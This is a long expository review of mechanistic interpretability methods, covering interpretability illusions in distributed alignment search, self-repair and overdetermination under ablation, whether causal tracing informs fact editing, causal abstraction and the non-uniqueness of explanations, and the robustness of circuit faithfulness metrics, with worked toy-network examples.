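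Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. DAS found directions in its MLP layers that could be patched to replace one fact's answer with another's, such as "Paris" with "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Removing the disconnected part again eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the MLP's neurons will usually vary with whatever the stream carries and its output matrix can write in almost any direction.

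### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of DAS, dispute the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to the toy network's third unit, which plainly carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction fails the test.

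This result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so the patch passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes once its remainder is rescaled, because every remainder in this network lies along the same line. The test therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones here, as Wu and colleagues say, though for a different reason. The test is more informative in GPT-2, because its MLP writes to 768 dimensions instead of one.

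They also object to the evidence from language models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial, since a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 already counts as about 50%. But in GPT-2 the average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a fall of 46.7% would cut those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Their objection to the experiment with facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and a direction that only has to turn one given answer into another need not represent anything general.

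The two groups agree on most of the measurements but interpret them differently. In the toy network, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3. The first direction adds 4 to the output and the second subtracts 4, so copying both units in full changes nothing. One could describe the first two units as two real pathways that always cancel. Wu and colleagues regard such structure as a fact about the network that a good method should find. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that rotating the toy network's hidden units would turn the "illusory" direction into the faithful one. They still think it unlikely that many MLPs contain strong effects that almost exactly cancel. They also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the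 view that such a patch reveals something the MLP has learned.

### Causes that hide one another

Patching a direction can suggest a cause where there is none. Ablation can also miss real causes. For example, suppose the output is the larger of two units, y = max(a, b), and both equal 1. Setting either unit to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 brings y to 0. An experimenter who ablates one unit at a time will wrongly conclude that neither affects the output.

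Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two or more causes act and each would have been enough to produce it. In a standard example that Mueller borrows, two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If "a caused y" means that y would not have happened without a, then neither throw caused the bottle to break. In preemption, by contrast, one cause acts and a second would act only if the first failed. Ablation will find the first cause, but it will find the backup only if the researcher removes the first and tests again.

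McGrath and colleagues measured something like preemption in the Chinchilla model, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

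Ablating a layer can lower the leading token's logit by less than the layer contributes to it. "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" traced this difference to the later layers. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally push the leading token's logit down, also pushed less after an ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing a layer that adds 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3. Only the attention response involves another component taking over from the missing layer, since the MLPs just suppress the logit less.

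Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly disables units and so encourages spare capacity. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, but they call this conjecture.

Self-repair is a problem for any automated search that ranks components by the effect of removing them, because the search measures how important a component is to a network that has already compensated for its loss. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by switching components on as well as off. In the example of y = max(a, b), switching on one unit when both start at 0 raises the output to 1, which reveals a cause that ablation missed. For y = min(a, b), which needs both units, only ablation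 reveals the dependence, so neither test is enough alone. Researchers can also ablate sets of components, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and too many larger sets to test them all.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had shown full overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of redundant components usually add up, so each component still has some measurable effect. But researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, so they may discard redundant components that contribute to the behavior.

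Scoring each component by its effect on the final output can also leave out the steps that lead up to it, because one event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Mueller gives an example from a circuit that earlier researchers had found in Pythia 70M, a very small language model, for continuing numbered lists. The circuit contained a latent for "the next number" in layer 3 with nothing leading into it. Mueller reran the search with that latent's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found the steps the first search had missed, by which the model recognises a list to continue: latents for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of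 numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If an intervention could show where a network stores a fact, that location should also be a good place to edit the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that the model completed correctly.

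The researchers used causal tracing to locate each fact. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle fell from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers from a run without noise into the noisy run and measured how much of the lost probability returned. They edited facts with ROME, which changes a single MLP's output matrix W to W + abᵀ, choosing the vectors a and b so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

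At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful on facts with stronger tracing results (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But they found similar results with other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It came close to that figure when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite the noise, a task they had designed to resemble tracing.

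Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention on a single direction in the MLP. When they deleted the disconnected part of that direction, the edit's score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a route that the network did not use before, even if the layer never held the fact. A successful edit is thus not evidence of where the fact was, though this is no fault in an editing method, whose purpose is to change the model. The mismatch does not discredit tracing either. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where information about the fact passes through the network, which need not be the best place to override it.

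### Activations that the network never produces

Misleading patches can't be recognised just by checking whether they produce activations that no input would. In the toy network, every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x). The misleading patch produced (3, 2, 1), which doesn't fit this form. Patching the third unit, which does carry the signal, gives (1, 0, 5), which doesn't fit it either.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such departures are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for a class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. The paper also measures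 departures in language models for three common methods: adding the difference between two classes' average activations, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS.

Some departures do no harm. If later weights map the unnatural part to zero, the output is the same as without it. To show how others can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

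u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the activations of its three units sum to more than zero. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), whose sums are 0.25 and 0.5. Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), whose sums are both 0. The third unit has an activation of 0 on all four inputs.

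The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5 and so counts as class A. Here u₁ and u₂ are both zero, and the whole score comes from u₃, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the score might wrongly conclude that the vector captures how the network recognises class A. When added to the second class-B input, the same vector produces a class-A score through u₁, as a real member of class A can.

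An unnatural patch may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context signal to the network. The network still classified the patched input as A when the signal was weak, but switched to the third class at a signal strength that would not have caused this switch for natural inputs. Researchers cannot test every context, so Grant and colleagues ask them to test their interventions in several and to report how far those interventions depart from natural activations.

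One remedy is to move each patched activation to the nearest blend of natural ones. In the small network, this moves both patched activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, and Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect was spurious. But a blend of natural activations can itself be unnatural. This one is the average of the two class-A inputs, yet the network doesn't assign it to class A. The remedy can therefore also cancel an effect that used a normal route, as it does for the second class-B input.

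Their main proposal is to train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. Suppose a patch should leave an activation ĥ that encodes a certain combination of properties. They average natural activations that already have this combination, call the result h*, and add a penalty to the training of DAS:

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In tests on artificial data, a version of the penalty also helped directions learned on one set of classes work on another. Across these runs, the size of the patched activations' departure from natural ones accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. The penalty requires labels for the relevant properties, and Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller departure can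 still activate a hidden route. They have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Claims that a single intervention supports

A single patch shows only how much replacing one activation with a particular value changed a particular output on one prompt. Repeating the patch on a sample of prompts supports a claim about its average effect on prompts of that kind. If ablating a component changes the output, the output depended on that component, at least relative to the replacement value. If the output stays the same, the component may still be active, with another component taking over when it is ablated. When a patch produces the intended answer, the inserted activation was enough to produce it in that setting, but the network may normally produce that answer in another way.

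To claim a mechanism, researchers also need evidence about which components write the information and which read it. Makelov and colleagues provide some for the direction they found in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified write along this direction. To check the reading side, Makelov and colleagues computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

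Finding the direction still does not identify a single part responsible for it. Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each layer-8 head separately, and no head flipped any answers. Together, the two heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out flipped fewer than 20% of answers. Counting flipped answers misses smaller contributions, but the result suggests that the heads produce the signal jointly. If so, patching them one at a time would not show how they do it.

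## Can incompatible explanations pass the same causal tests?

Researchers can test a whole mechanism, not just single components, by writing it down as an algorithm, using the algorithm to predict the results of many different patches, and counting how often the network behaves as predicted. They call this causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops it into a formal theory and uses it to describe activation patching, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering in a common language.

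Even if a network passes every such test, we can conclude that it runs the algorithm only if rival algorithms would have failed at least one of them.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

Take the function XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- either but not both: (A or B) and not (A and B);
- one without the other: (A and not B) or (B and not A).

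The two formulas give the same output on all four inputs, so nobody can tell from a network's outputs which one it uses. But their intermediate steps differ. The either-but-not-both formula computes P = "A or B" and Q = "A and B", then outputs "P and not Q". The one-without-the-other formula computes R = "A and not B" and S = "B and not A", then outputs "R or S".

Now consider a small network with two hidden layers:

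u₁ = ReLU(A − B), u₂ = ReLU(B − A), u₃ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃), v₂ = ReLU(u₃)

It outputs 1 if v₁ − v₂ is more than ½, and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | v₁ | v₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To test a formula, we first need an alignment, which assigns each variable in the formula a set of activations in the network, with no activation assigned twice. The values of the activations assigned to P count as "P = 1" if the network produces them on inputs for which P is 1. If the same values occur both when P is 1 and when P is 0, the alignment fails.

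We then carry out interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a prediction attached. We choose a base input, a source input and a variable. In the formula, we give the variable the value it has on the source input, keep everything else as it is on the base input, and work out the result. In the network, we copy the aligned activations from the source run into the base run and see whether the output matches. The score is

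interchange intervention accuracy = matching outputs / interventions tried

Suppose we align P with v₁ and Q with v₂, then copy Q from the source (1, 1) into the base (1, 0). In the formula, P stays at 1 and Q becomes 1, so the output should change from 1 to 0. In the network, v₁ stays at 1 and v₂ becomes 1, so v₁ − v₂ is 0 and the output does change to 0. Every other choice of base, source and variable also gives a match, even when both variables are patched at once, so the either-but-not-both formula scores 100%.

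But the other formula scores 100% too. We align R with u₁ and S with u₂, and copy R from (1, 0) into (1, 1). The formula predicts an output of 1. In the network, the first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1), the second becomes (2, 1), and the output is 1. Again, all the other interventions match. A researcher who tested only one formula would get a perfect score and not learn that the other fits equally well.

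### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often incompatible explanations pass the same causal tests. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics and asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

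One study tested two ways of searching for explanations of a network. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, then works out what its units compute. One network trained on XOR contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly, with a total of 45,543 valid interpretations, or about 536 per circuit. In "what-then-where", a researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network that aligns with it. This search found 159 perfect alignments. Different algorithms aligned with the same network, and the same algorithm aligned with different parts of it.

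A circuit can have many interpretations partly because we must choose which of a unit's activations count as true. Suppose a unit's activations on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we count anything above 0 as true, the unit computes "or", but if we count only 2 as true, it computes "and". Some interpretations differ only in minor ways, such as whether they describe a unit as computing "or" or its negation, with the next gate adjusted to match. The number of distinct algorithms therefore matters more than the total number of interpretations. Even XOR has many distinct algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count 56 short formulas for it.

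Larger networks had more valid explanations. Training a network on several Boolean functions at once reduced the number, but generally not to one. A network trained on images of handwritten digits also had competing circuits.

These counts are hard to extrapolate to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Testing a language model on thousands of varied prompts would rule out far more wrong explanations, but the model also has vastly more places in which to find an alignment, too many to check. In either case, a perfect score does not show that an explanation is unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that an algorithm and a network can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without that agreement determining where the network represents each variable.

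### Alignment maps that can match anything

In the XOR network, each variable corresponds to a single neuron. In trained networks, variables are usually spread over many neurons, which is why *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024) introduced DAS, the search method from the previous section. In general terms, researchers apply an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to the activations h of a layer:

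z = φ(h)

Researchers map the network's activations h to z = φ(h) and assign some coordinates of z to each variable. They then copy those coordinates from the source run to get z′, and convert z′ back to activations with h′ = φ⁻¹(z′). In DAS, φ is a rotation or reflection, φ(h) = Wh, and training finds the matrix W that gives the best match. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

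Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it;
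- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The assumptions about activations are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct. They concede that some networks cannot produce every output, but argue that language models seem able to do so in practice.

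An unrestricted map succeeds because it can compute the algorithm's variables itself. Each input produces a distinct activation in the layer, so φ can identify the input and calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm. Patching then creates combinations of values that no input produces, such as P = 0 with Q = 1. φ⁻¹ can map these combinations to any activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The score is therefore perfect even though the network contributes little beyond a record of its input and a way to produce each output.

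The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, built from reversible neural networks, and compared them with linear ones on a version of the names task from the previous section. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only those with at least 160 million learn the task.

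The non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in models of every size while the weights were still random. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained.

A network that cannot do a task can still get an interchange score near 100%. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the score is just ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are the same input, because the patch then changes nothing. An untrained network would fail those cases, but they are rare when researchers choose the two inputs separately. A map can therefore succeed on almost all the interventions even if the network never gives the right answer unaided. For this reason, interpreting an interchange score also requires the network's ordinary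 accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues report as well.

Non-linear maps also changed conclusions about where a trained network stores a variable. In another experiment, a small network classified whether two pairs of items stood in the same relation, with both pairs matching or both differing. The natural algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the first two layers well and the third much worse, which might suggest that the third layer no longer represented the two checks separately. Non-linear maps made the algorithm fit all three layers almost perfectly, but the most complex ones also scored over 80% on untrained versions of the network.

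The exception was an algorithm that stores the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the network's activations did contain the item's identity, and suggest that their maps were too small to use it. So the theorem's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, though perhaps not with larger maps.

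### What a restriction to linear maps assumes

These results create the dilemma in the paper's title. If researchers allow any map, a perfect match is no evidence that the network runs the algorithm. A good match is hard enough to achieve with only linear maps that it counts as some evidence, but this restriction assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly. A poor match could then mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it encodes the variables in some other way. Whether networks encode concepts linearly is a separate empirical question, which researchers can't settle with a causal abstraction test that assumes an answer.

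Even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues found cases in which a linear map's score exceeded the network's own accuracy.

Powerful probes raised a similar problem, which Sutter and colleagues say the probing literature never resolved. But the remedies proposed for probes at least show the trade-off between complexity and accuracy, and others have already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. Researchers can also report how complex a map has to be to reach a given score. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached 100% as the model trained, while the untrained model needed a more complex map. This difference distinguishes the trained network from the random one even though their best scores are the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses comparisons with random networks in a similar way. Researchers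 still lack a principled rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth.

Testing on new inputs also helps if they differ enough from the training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it scored low, apparently because it had learned about particular names rather than their order. But the maps that scored 100% on random networks did so on sentences held out from training, so an ordinary test set was not enough to reveal the problem. The new inputs have to vary whatever the map might have memorised, which researchers have to guess.

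Another approach replaces the restriction on φ with an assumption about the network's causal structure. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a causal abstraction from data, without anyone proposing one in advance, if the effects among the low-level variables have low rank. Roughly, this means that many neurons have similar functions, so a few underlying factors account for their effects. Identifiability is therefore achievable, but researchers would have to justify the low-rank assumption for each network.

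### Old arguments about rocks and computers

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades before mechanistic interpretability existed. They argued that if a system implements a computation whenever some mapping exists between its physical states and the computation's states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that the mapping must also preserve the effects of interventions, and that whether a system implements a computation always depends on which class of translations is permitted. They think the right class depends on what we want from an explanation, especially whether it helps to predict how a system will generalise.

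On this view, much of what Sutter and colleagues say is correct, because the restriction on maps is part of the claim. The view also gives a reason to prefer linear maps apart from their success in tests, which is that a later component can easily use a variable it can read linearly. This reason is plausible but not decisive, because later components are themselves non-linear.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also show how easily a translation can introduce a step that seemed absent. Suppose a circuit receives two pairs of shapes. One unit, D₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. Another, D₂, uses all four shapes to compute the final answer in one step, and is 1 if both pairs match or both differ. No unit checks the second pair alone. But we can define a new variable, B₂, that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. Described with D₁ and B₂, the circuit checks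 each pair and then compares the results. The translation loses no information, because D₁ and B₂ together determine D₂.

The new description makes interventions more complicated. To make the first check come out false without affecting the second, we must fix D₁ at 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it indicates whether the second pair differs. If changing a step means replacing another unit's function, it is reasonable to doubt that the circuit "contains" that step. Restricting which translations are allowed therefore also restricts which operations count as changing a single variable.

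### When two explanations conflict

Some explanations that pass the same tests are the same explanation in different variables, and others are partial descriptions of one process. In the XOR network, the one-without-the-other formula is true of the first hidden layer and the either-but-not-both formula is true of the second. The network computes the exclusive cases first, then combines them into "or", alongside "and". Each formula is incomplete, but neither is false when stated with its alignment.

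The two formulas can still lead to different expectations. The unit u₃ computes "A and B". A researcher who had accepted the either-but-not-both formula might expect that holding u₃ at zero would turn the network into an "or", which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. But the outputs stay the same on all four inputs, because u₃ adds the same amount to v₁ and v₂, and the two contributions cancel. Both formulas passed all their own tests, but none of those tests held u₃ at zero.

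Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or allow people to control it, and several explanations can do that. Those who think understanding requires a single explanation need stricter criteria, or several complementary ones. The u₃ example suggests that even the pragmatic view needs some care, because an explanation that predicts the effects of one set of interventions can mislead about another.

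In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the field by arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They also argue that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined quantity. This is compatible with everything Méloux and colleagues found, because two different explanations can fit a network equally well.

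Researchers sometimes prefer an explanation that fits a network imperfectly. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two shapes match, except for one pair that it wrongly treats as matching. Strictly, it implements an algorithm with that exception built in. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may nonetheless explain more, because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented that pair. Choosing it means accepting a lower accuracy score, so accuracy alone cannot pick out the best explanation, even where scores differ.

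### Dependence on the set of inputs

A wrong explanation can also pass if the test inputs don't distinguish it from the right one. Suppose a network has two inputs, copies the first to a middle unit and then to the output, and ignores the second. Suppose also that the tests use only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). An explanation that says the middle unit copies the second input would pass every test, because the middle unit has the predicted value on both inputs, and setting it to 0 or 1 changes the output as predicted. But on the input (1, 0), the explanation predicts an output of 0 and the network outputs 1.

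Any explanation tested on a limited set of inputs may fail on others, because we can imagine a network that behaves identically on that set and differently outside it. This explanation also named the wrong cause on the inputs it covered, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the error on (1, 0) exposes that mistake. People study mechanisms partly to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where this kind of mistake matters most.

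A modest remedy is to include the condition in the claim by saying that the explanation holds when the two inputs are equal. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) treats the issue more generally by classifying abstractions according to the environments in which they must remain valid. The strictest class covers every possible environment. For language models, the practical difficulty is noticing which properties of the test prompts always occur together.

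### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, which is an easier question than which algorithm a network runs. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this for networks h₁ and h₂, they make variants of each by changing components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its algorithm alone. They then check whether h₁'s internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of h₂, and do the same for h₂. After n rounds, with s the number of times that a network was closer to its own variant, they calculate

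congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and congruity is 0. If the networks are closer to their own variants only half the time, s is n and congruity is 1, so the comparison cannot distinguish them.

Sun and Toneva checked the congruity measure on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

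Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the names task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium share a circuit, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, in line with those findings. Two cross-family pairs had unexpectedly high scores, which they could not fully explain. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

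The method still has the earlier problems. Researchers must identify a circuit before they can alter the rest of the network, and Méloux and colleagues found that a network can have many circuits. The similarity measure also favours linear encodings, as DAS does, because it is based on how well a linear transformation turns one network's representations into the other's. Even if the method reliably showed that two networks are equivalent, it would not determine which of several fitting explanations applies to both.

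### Stating the assumptions

If a causal conclusion depends on which maps, interventions and inputs researchers allow, readers need to know those choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) proposes a reporting rule modelled on economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to explain what would have to be true for their data to reveal it.

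Under the proposal, authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section in the main text would list their assumptions and the reasons for believing each one. For every core assumption, they would test it, analyze what happens if it fails, or describe the evidence that would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if key assumptions were wrong. For a circuit found by patching, the list might include the assumptions that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways and that patching did not activate a dormant one, neither of which a large patching effect establishes.

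Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some. In eight, the authors wholly or partly relied on a validation score, such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy, without separating it from the assumptions behind the causal claim. Two other people then coded 30 papers and found no dedicated sections there either. Between 19 and 26 of those papers substituted a score for a statement of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

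The larger audit is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they would have missed a section on assumptions in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for them. One of the researchers later coded 20 of the 30 papers, again from abstracts. The evidence from full texts therefore comes from ten papers that Lin and Liu chose deliberately and one person coded. They acknowledge that this cannot show how common the problem is, and base their argument on the logic of causal claims instead.

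They also anticipate the objection that authors would fill such sections with boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty checklists. The sections' usefulness would depend heavily on which assumptions authors thought to include. Lin and Liu list two for causal abstraction: that the correspondence between network and algorithm survives intervention, and that the search found a genuine alignment rather than a statistical artefact. An author could state both without mentioning the class of alignment maps or the range of inputs, even though changing either can turn a failed match into a perfect one.

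## How much of a behaviour does a circuit account for?

Researchers who state every assumption behind a circuit must still say how much of the behaviour it explains. The usual measures come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In it, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small does the names task, where the model must predict the name that has occurred only once. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and was one of the largest described in a language model at the time. It includes early heads that detect the repeated name, the heads in layers 7 and 8, and the later name movers, which copy the right name.

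Let F(X) be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when the components in X run normally and researchers ablate the rest. Write M for the whole model and C for the circuit. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to be:

- faithful, meaning that F(C) is close to F(M);
- complete, meaning that removing any set of heads K from the circuit has about the same result as removing K from the model, so F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K);
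- minimal, meaning that for every head in the circuit there is some set K such that, once K is gone, removing the head as well changes F noticeably.

A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose two heads do the same job and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them gives the right output, but if that head is removed, the circuit fails while the full model still works because it has the other. The completeness test, which removes the same subset of heads from the circuit and the model and compares the results, would catch this if researchers tried the right subset. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them or search for damaging ones.

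The minimality test allows other heads to be removed first because backup heads can hide a head's contribution. For example, one layer-7 head looks important once three heads with the same function are gone, because removing it then lowers F from 0.92 to 0.24. Removing another head in that group lowers F only from 0.43 to 0.24. With two name movers already gone, removing a third instead raised F from 1.91 to 2.11, so a head can pass the test without helping the model find the right name.

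### What counts as zero

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. This is the ratio F(C)/F(M), which implicitly treats a logit difference of 0 as no performance. But a model with everything ablated may still favour the right name, for instance because mean ablation preserves whatever the prompts have in common. One can subtract this baseline, F(∅):

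faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 and the circuit's is 3.5. If full ablation gives 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.5/4.0, or 87.5%. If full ablation gives 2.0, the same circuit, with the same output, has a faithfulness of 1.5/2.0, or 75%.

The baseline can also raise the score. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model learns a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. On one kind of label, the intact model favours the right answer by 0.55, a circuit of 79 heads by 0.27, and the model with no heads by −0.14. The simple ratio of the circuit's score to the intact model's is 49%, but measured from the no-heads baseline the circuit recovers 59%. When enlarged to 189 heads, the circuit scored 0.89 higher than the intact model, a simple ratio of about 260%. A score that far above 100% means the circuit leaves out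 components that work against the behaviour, so it is a poor description of what the whole model does. The paper also acknowledges that its account is no longer a sparse circuit.

### How the ablation changes the verdict

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-scored the names circuit. They identified six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer, such as which components to replace and with what value. They compared seven earlier papers and found no two with the same set of choices.

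Wang and colleagues specified which heads feed which, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes its input to every later component, whereas ablating one connection, or edge, changes the input to a single component. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. At the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, even though this test best matches the original hypothesis. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position. The circuit also did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to") than when it came second.

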